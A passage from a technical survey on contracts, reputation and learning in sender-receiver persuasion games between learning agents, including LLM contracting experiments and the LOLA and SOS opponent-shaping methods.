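Contracts also made the learning problem larger. The sender had 36 combinations of p and c to choose from instead of 6 values of p, but training still lasted 2,000 episodes. If it had tried all its options equally often, it would have tried each about 56 times instead of 333. The receiver had to learn whether to accept each of the 36 offers while it was also learning whether to follow the advice. When the price is 1, the receiver keeps nothing whatever it does, so it can't learn from those episodes which actions are good.

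A linear contract is still one of the easier kinds to learn. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) covers a paying party that learns its best contract by trial and error. With linear contracts, the party's total shortfall over S rounds grows roughly as S^(2/3), so halving the average shortfall takes about 8 times as many rounds. With general contracts that set a separate payment for each of ten possible outcomes, halving it would take at least about 4,000 times as many. These results do not cover the gridworld sender, which also chooses p and faces a receiver that is still learning.

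Sreenivas and Larson do not test any of these causes. Reporting how often trained receivers rejected offers would show how much of the loss came from rejections. Fixing the price at zero while still letting the receiver refuse would separate the effect of the accept-or-reject decision from the effect of charging.

#### Advice that ignores the payment

Even perfect learning would not have produced the best contract for the pair. The payment changes the sender's reward, but the sender's "selfish" advice still follows the policy that would be best for the sender if it were not paid.

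At 60° and a price of 0.8, the sender earns 1.3 from each apple and 0.87 from each diamond. This gives it the same preferences as an agent at 34°, close to the 30° that would maximise the joint reward. If the sender recalculated its own best route, it would therefore recommend something close to the compromise policy, which would give the pair about 82 by the estimate in the previous section. Full honesty would give the pair 73, and the actual pairs earned 54 with poor sight and 58 with good sight.

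### Contracts that pay for particular actions

In other experiments, contracts between learning agents have raised the joint reward. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied social dilemmas, where each agent does better by acting selfishly but all of them do worse if everyone does. In one of them, Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, and cleaning the river earns no reward. Under a contract, the other agents pay whoever cleans it for each piece of rubbish removed.

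One agent proposes the contract, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the contract changes their rewards, but they can still act as they like. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Suppose a contract makes a defector pay the other agent 1.5. If only one defects, both now lose 1.5, so each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

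Christoffersen and colleagues prove that such contracts maximise joint reward in every equilibrium where no agent can gain by changing its behaviour at any point in the game. The proof requires that all agents see the full state, only one agent proposes contracts, and the contract can attach large enough payments to any combination of state and actions. The proposer keeps the entire gain because it only has to offer the others what they would earn without a contract.

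| | Christoffersen and colleagues | Sreenivas and Larson |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | One of the agents that act | The sender, which cannot act |
| What the payment depends on | Particular states and actions | The receiver's total reward |
| Who acts | All the agents | Only the receiver |
| Whose incentives change | Those of the agents that act | The sender's |

The two settings also differ in how much a contract could add. In a social dilemma, the agents waste most of the available reward without a contract. In the gridworld, unpaid advice already brought large gains. By the estimates above, paying for full honesty would have added only about 4 to 13 to the joint reward between 30° and 60°, and fairly small losses from learning could cancel that.

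Christoffersen and colleagues also had trouble with learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, standard reinforcement learning found contracts that led to full cooperation, but it fell short of this in Cleanup with four or eight agents. They suggest that the proposer was judging contracts by how agents behaved before they had learned to respond to those contracts.

Their remedy is to train in two stages. For the first nine-tenths of training, the program imposes random contracts so that the agents learn how to act under each. It then freezes that behaviour and trains the agents only to propose and accept contracts. In the more complex games, this method matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise the joint reward, except in one game with two agents and little conflict between them.

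#### Evidence from later experiments

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, also trained their agents in stages. Here the acting agent receives the payment, which is a fixed share of the value of the result. It chooses between a cheap language model and a more capable one, and decides how much text the model may generate. At some share it may switch to the capable model, but only if that model is also the better choice for the pair, which is the same condition as ĉ < 1.

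The agent first learned to respond to randomly chosen shares, and its learning was then frozen. A principal, the party that offers the contract, tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds against this agent and settled on one close to the theoretical optimum. This supports the idea that unfinished learning contributed to the gridworld losses, although this task is much simpler than the gridworld.

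Tłuczek and colleagues show how badly a greedy proposer can do. They build on *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in which a principal learns to use a series of contracts to guide an agent through a task. In their version, two agents collect coins, and the principal offers them a share of the proceeds. Acting has a cost, and the agents can refuse an offer.

| Principal | Total reward |
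|---|---|
| None | 44.6 |
| Always keeps a third of the proceeds | 45.5 |
| Maximises its own reward | 3.4 |
| Also avoids unequal rewards | 45.5 |

The greedy principal left the agents with too little reason to collect coins. Tłuczek and colleagues had already made the principal learn more slowly than the agents, so that it would not cut their share to zero before they learned to refuse. In the gridworld, where the sender also sets the price in its own interest, refusals may have caused a smaller loss of the same kind.

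Contracts between language models have worked better. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models propose, vote on and sign payment contracts in four social dilemmas. With contracts, the models achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7% without any such mechanism.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of models in a board game where players often need each other's chips to reach a goal. When the models could sign contracts that specified which squares each would pay for, the average joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

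On boards where only one player needed help, the weaker player's reward rose by 68% and the stronger player's did not change significantly, whereas in the gridworld the less informed agent usually lost. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger player failed to spot ways of using its advantage and settled for balanced terms. When the contracts transferred points instead of covering squares, which is closer to a linear contract, the terms were often very unequal.

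#### Who makes the first offer

In Sreenivas and Larson's gridworld, the sender always makes the offer. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) shows that the order of offers can matter even for perfectly rational agents. In this model, the sender's messages are cheap talk, but either agent can commit to payments that depend on the state and the receiver's action. For example, a shopkeeper might guarantee a refund for a faulty product, or a customer might promise a technician a tip for a successful repair.

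An equilibrium with the highest possible joint reward always exists if the receiver commits first and the sender responds with its own commitment, but may not exist if the sender commits first. One of Geffner's examples has two equally likely states and two actions. In each state, one action gives the sender 3 and the other gives the receiver 2, and the actions swap roles between the states. The pair would earn 3 if the receiver always chose the sender's preferred action. But when the sender commits first, no equilibrium gives the pair more than 2.5, which is what they would earn if the receiver always took the same action.

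Even when the receiver commits first, the game can have equilibria that leave the pair worse off than having no payments. Geffner's receiver can also base its payments on the realized state, whereas payments under a linear contract depend only on the receiver's reward. A gridworld experiment in which the receiver proposed the price would show whether changing the proposer affects only how the agents divide the reward or also how much they earn together.

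## Repetition, foresight and speed of learning

Most results on persuasion assume that the sender is bound to its announced policy. Without that commitment, the sender may still follow the policy if it expects to send many more messages and lying now would make the receiver less likely to believe later messages.

### What a reputation needs

Lin and colleagues cite the standard argument that commitment emerges by itself when one long-lived sender faces a series of receivers who each act once. They add that the receivers need some way to pass on what they learn. Otherwise, the sender can claim to follow an honest policy while following a selfish one.

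In the letter game, suppose the professor writes to a new recruiter about each student, and every recruiter can see all past letters and how the students turned out. Recruiters follow the professor's recommendations until a recommended student proves weak, and then ignore the professor for good. An honest professor gets an average of ⅓ per student. A professor who recommends one weak student gets an extra 1 now but loses ⅓ on every later student. With a discount factor of γ, that future loss is worth γ/(3(1 − γ)), so honesty is optimal if γ is at least 0.75.

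Most recruiters also have to check the record. A disgraced professor can recommend everyone and still earn 1 from each recruiter who ignores it. If more than a third ignore it, recommending everyone earns more than honesty, however patient the professor is. If a tenth ignore it, γ has to be at least 0.81 for honesty to earn at least as much.

Even with a complete record, the professor gets less than it would under commitment. Under commitment, it would recommend half of the weak students. But recruiters who see only past letters and results can't tell whether recommending a particular weak student followed that policy or broke it. The professor will therefore recommend every weak student unless each such recommendation lowers its future reward by as much as it adds now. Lying then gains the professor nothing overall, so its average reward cannot exceed the ⅓ it gets by being honest.

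| Arrangement | Professor | Recruiter | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record, no commitment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared record, honest letters | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Commitment to the professor's best policy | ⅔ | 0 | ⅔ |

Reputation therefore produces the same joint gain as commitment in this game and divides it more evenly. The professor could do better if recruiters thought the 50% policy might be binding, because a patient professor could then act as if it were.

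### Refusing good advice to get better advice

Lin and colleagues warn that a recruiter who deals with the same professor for years may refuse to hire anyone until the professor's letters become more honest.

The professor has left the recruiter with almost nothing to lose by refusing. If the professor recommends 45% of the weak students, refusing loses the recruiter only 0.03 per student, while the professor loses 0.63. If the professor then becomes honest, the recruiter gains 0.3 per student, so the gain from one student makes up for the loss from refusing nine.

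The refusals reduce the pair's joint reward by ⅔ per student, and honest letters afterwards only return it to its earlier level. In this version of the game, the recruiter's foresight shifts bargaining power without increasing the joint reward. If a weak hire lowers the recruiter's reward by 2 instead of 1, honesty also raises the joint reward, from ½ to ⅔ per student, but the pair needs three honest letters to make up for each refusal.

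The professor may also hold out, hoping the recruiter gives in first. Lin and colleagues say the recruiter's optimal policy is then undefined. If the professor really is bound to its policy, refusing achieves nothing, because the next letter will be no more honest than the last.

The recruiter's own information makes it harder to exploit but also weakens its threat to ignore the professor's letters. Suppose the recruiter has a private test that is right 80% of the time. If it ignores the letters, it hires everyone who tests well, and the professor earns 0.4 per student. That is more than the ⅓ the professor would earn by being honest, so neither a refusal to read the letters nor a ruined reputation can make the professor fully honest. The most honest policy the professor would accept recommends all the strong students and 10% of the weak ones. The recruiter would then earn 0.27 per student,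 twice what it earns from its test alone.

### When today's action decides what advice comes next

Foresight matters even with a committed sender if the receiver's actions affect which situations it will face. Gan and colleagues give an example with three places. At the first, the receiver can guess which of two actions is rewarded. It gains 1 if right and loses 1 if wrong, and only the sender knows the answer. After guessing, it reaches a second place, from which it can return for another guess or move on to the third, where the sender wants it to go.

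If the sender always reveals the answer, it earns 6 when the receiver is short-sighted and moves on. It earns only 1.33 when the receiver is far-sighted, because the receiver then keeps going back for more answers.

The sender can respond by making its advice worse. If it gives the right answer 10% of the time and picks at random otherwise, the guesses are barely worth making, so the receiver moves on and the sender earns 5.55. Or the sender can always give the right answer but threaten to stop advising a receiver that turns back, which brings its reward back up to 6. The threat is also better for the receiver than the unreliable advice, since its one guess is worth 1 instead of 0.1. But the receiver would do better still if the sender gave the answers without a threat.

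Gan and colleagues show that finding a good policy for the sender is computationally hard when receivers are far-sighted in general. Unless P = NP, the share of the best possible reward that an efficient method can guarantee falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of states in which the receiver is uncertain. Their threat avoids this problem by making a far-sighted receiver act like one that expects no further advice, and the sender can efficiently compute its best policy against such a receiver.

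The hardness result covers policies that depend only on the current state or on a fixed number of recent steps. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* shows that a sender can do better by using the whole history. The sender then has to reward the receiver later only if the receiver passed up a good opportunity in order to follow advice. An efficient method can find the best such policy if the designer accepts that the receiver might gain slightly by disobeying. The model assumes that the sender stops giving advice after any disobedience, which would be a weak threat to a receiver that can already see most of the information it needs.

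### Senders that learn while they advise

The problem is much easier when each receiver acts once and cares only about its immediate reward. *Sequential Information Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies a platform that guides a stream of such receivers, for example a ride-hailing company advising its drivers. The platform cares about the long run, and each driver's choice affects the situation the next driver faces.

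Their sender starts without knowing its own rewards, how likely each outcome is or how actions change the state. To encourage exploration, it makes optimistic estimates of the rewards of options it has rarely tried. It is pessimistic about what the receivers believe and leaves a margin for error, as Li and Lin's sender does. Over T episodes, the sender's total shortfall grows roughly as √T, so halving the average shortfall per episode takes about four times as many episodes.

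This method still requires the sender to know the receivers' rewards. Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues (2024) removed that requirement in *Markov Persuasion Processes*, but while learning, their sender sometimes gives advice that is not in the receiver's interest. They prove that the total harm from such advice and the sender's own total shortfall both grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

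*Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems* (Sun and Nayyar, 2025) allows the receivers to have private information as well. Its method works backwards from the last step and finds the sender's best policy if the receivers are short-sighted. If the receivers are far-sighted, it finds a policy that they will follow, but that policy may not be the best one for the sender.

A platform that has advised one group of drivers should be able to use what it learned when advising the next. In *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion*, Turna, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) studied a sender that faces a series of related tasks and uses earlier ones to choose its starting policy and learning settings. They aim for an average shortfall per task that grows as √(Vm), where m is the number of rounds in a task and V is small when the tasks are similar. If V falls to a quarter, the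 shortfall halves. They prove that the sender learns faster when tasks are similar and keeps the usual guarantees when they are unrelated.

In the version where actions change the state, Turna and colleagues assume that receivers follow every recommendation, because the advice becomes reliable in the long run. But a receiver that acts only once gains nothing from better advice later. Faster learning by the sender could help receivers by shortening the period of bad advice. After that period, faster learning helps the sender get closer to its own best policy, which in the letter game leaves the recruiter with nothing.

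### Working out the policy from experience

*Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) drops the usual assumption that the sender announces the signaling scheme it commits to. The receiver sees a message, acts on its estimate of what the message means and then observes the true state. Its estimate is the share of times each state has followed that message in the past.

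They prove that after k rounds, the sender's expected loss compared with an announced policy is at most the sum, over all messages s, of

√(p(s)/k) × ν(s)/d(s)

Here p(s) is how often the sender uses message s, and ν(s) measures how uncertain the state still is after that message. The distance from the receiver's correct belief to the point at which it would choose a different action is d(s). A message that only just persuades the receiver has a small d(s), so a slight error in the receiver's estimate can change its action.

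The professor's best policy is the worst case, because it leaves the recruiter exactly indifferent and d is zero. The table applies the bound to three safer policies. The last column, calculated separately, shows what the professor would earn per student from a recruiter who has experience with about 100 students.

| Weak students recommended | Professor's reward, policy announced | Students needed to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 | Professor's reward after about 100 students |
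|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.63 | About 23,000 | 0.43 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 400 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

The bound is conservative, but it ranks the policies correctly. After 100 students, a recruiter facing the 45% policy still has about a 30% chance of wrongly concluding that recommended students are not worth hiring. The professor does better with the 25% policy, which also gives the pair 0.66 per student instead of 0.46. A sender that has to teach its policy by example therefore has a selfish reason to be more honest, and the pair avoids losses from misunderstanding.

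Probine and colleagues found the same tendency when they optimised a policy for safety alerts. Their policy used fewer messages than the best announced policy and made the best response to each message more distinct. They also show that learning a signalling policy can take more examples than learning the strategy of a leader with no private information, because the receiver has to learn how messages relate to states.

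Their receiver observes the true state whichever action it takes, but a real recruiter may never learn whether a student it rejected was strong. If the first few recommended students happen to be weak, the recruiter may stop hiring and never collect the evidence that would change its mind.

### Receivers that learn from their rewards

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) drops the sender's commitment, so persuasion and cheap talk become the same problem. In each round, the receiver's learning algorithm sets its response to every message, and the sender can then choose any signalling policy, even one designed to exploit those responses.

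The outcome depends on what the receiver's algorithm guarantees. Over a long run, a no-regret learner does nearly as well on average as if it had always used the single best response to each message, chosen in hindsight. A no-swap-regret learner meets a stricter standard, in that it also could not have gained much by switching to a different action every time it took a particular action after a given message.

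Against any no-regret learner, the sender can get close to its commitment payoff, the most it could get if it were able to commit. It only has to use one suitable policy in every round and wait for the receiver to learn it. The receiver's slow learning makes consistency worthwhile, much as a shared record does. With common learning algorithms, however, the guaranteed limit on the sender's shortfall shrinks so slowly that halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

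It shrinks slowly because mistakes that slightly reduce the receiver's reward can reduce the sender's reward much more. Suppose the receiver makes a mistake in one round out of ten, and each mistake reduces its own reward by 0.1 and the sender's by 1. The receiver then loses an average of 0.01 per round, while the sender loses 0.1.

The sender can't do much better than its commitment payoff against a no-swap-regret learner either, even if it knows the algorithm and changes its policy every round. Lin and Chen prove that a sender can exploit some learners with only the weaker guarantee. These learners favour whichever action has done best so far, so the sender can profit by repeatedly changing what a message means while they are still adjusting.

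Exploiting the weaker learner this way takes at least three actions, so it doesn't work in the letter game, where the recruiter can only hire or reject. Suppose the professor is honest about 100 students and then recommends the next 100 regardless of quality. A recruiter that goes by its average reward from past recommendations keeps hiring until its early gains are used up. The professor averages ⅔, the same as its commitment payoff. With only two actions, the two standards are equivalent, because replacing every "hire" with "reject" is the same as always rejecting.

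Whether the pair benefits depends on what the sender would commit to. In Crawford and Sobel's one-dimensional model, it would commit to telling the truth, so consistent honesty towards a learning receiver would eventually benefit both agents. But the sender has to consider future rewards to recognise this. Condorelli and Furlan's senders learned only the immediate reward from each message, and exaggeration brings a higher immediate reward whenever the receiver believes it.

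Lin and Chen's upper limit also holds only if the receiver has no private information. They cite earlier work on auctions and other games in which a principal sometimes did much better than its commitment payoff against a privately informed agent, even when the agent had no swap regret. A receiver's own observations could therefore make the receiver easier to exploit while it learns, although they raise its outside option.

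### Anticipating the other agent's next update

A learner can also try to influence how the other agent learns. An ordinary learner improves its policy as if the other agent's policy were fixed. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), each agent predicts the other's next update and takes it into account when choosing its own policy. Lin and colleagues' signalling gradient accounts for how the receiver will respond to a message, but not for how the receiver will learn from the result.

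*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) tested its method, LOLA, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary learners ended up defecting regardless of what the other agent had done. Pairs of LOLA learners mostly learned tit-for-tat, in which each agent cooperates as long as the other does. Both earned more than ordinary learners, so their joint reward was higher.

In an earlier version of their study, Noukhovitch and colleagues applied LOLA to the circle game. LOLA improved the agents' results and made training more stable, especially when the conflict was strong. This may be because a receiver that anticipates the sender's learning can foresee that taking full advantage of a message will make the next one less informative.

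Anticipation can also backfire, as *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows with a simple game. One agent picks a number x and the other picks y. The first earns 2x − (x + y)² and the second earns 2y − (x + y)², so each wants its own number to be high and the sum to be low. A LOLA learner expects the other agent to back down if it raises its own number. When both expect this, both numbers end up too high. The LOLA figures below assume that each agent predicts an update of step size 0.1.

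| Outcome | x + y | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the pair | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two ordinary learners | 1 | 0 |
| Two LOLA learners | 1.33 | −0.89 |

The same work proposes a modified method, SOS, that avoids this failure. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) then tested the two methods against each other in this game. Two SOS learners earned more than two LOLA learners, but a LOLA learner could exploit an SOS learner. A designer who wants the highest reward for their own agent does best to choose LOLA, whichever method the other side uses. Unless the two designers coordinate, both will probably choose LOLA, and both agents will earn less than if they had used SOS.
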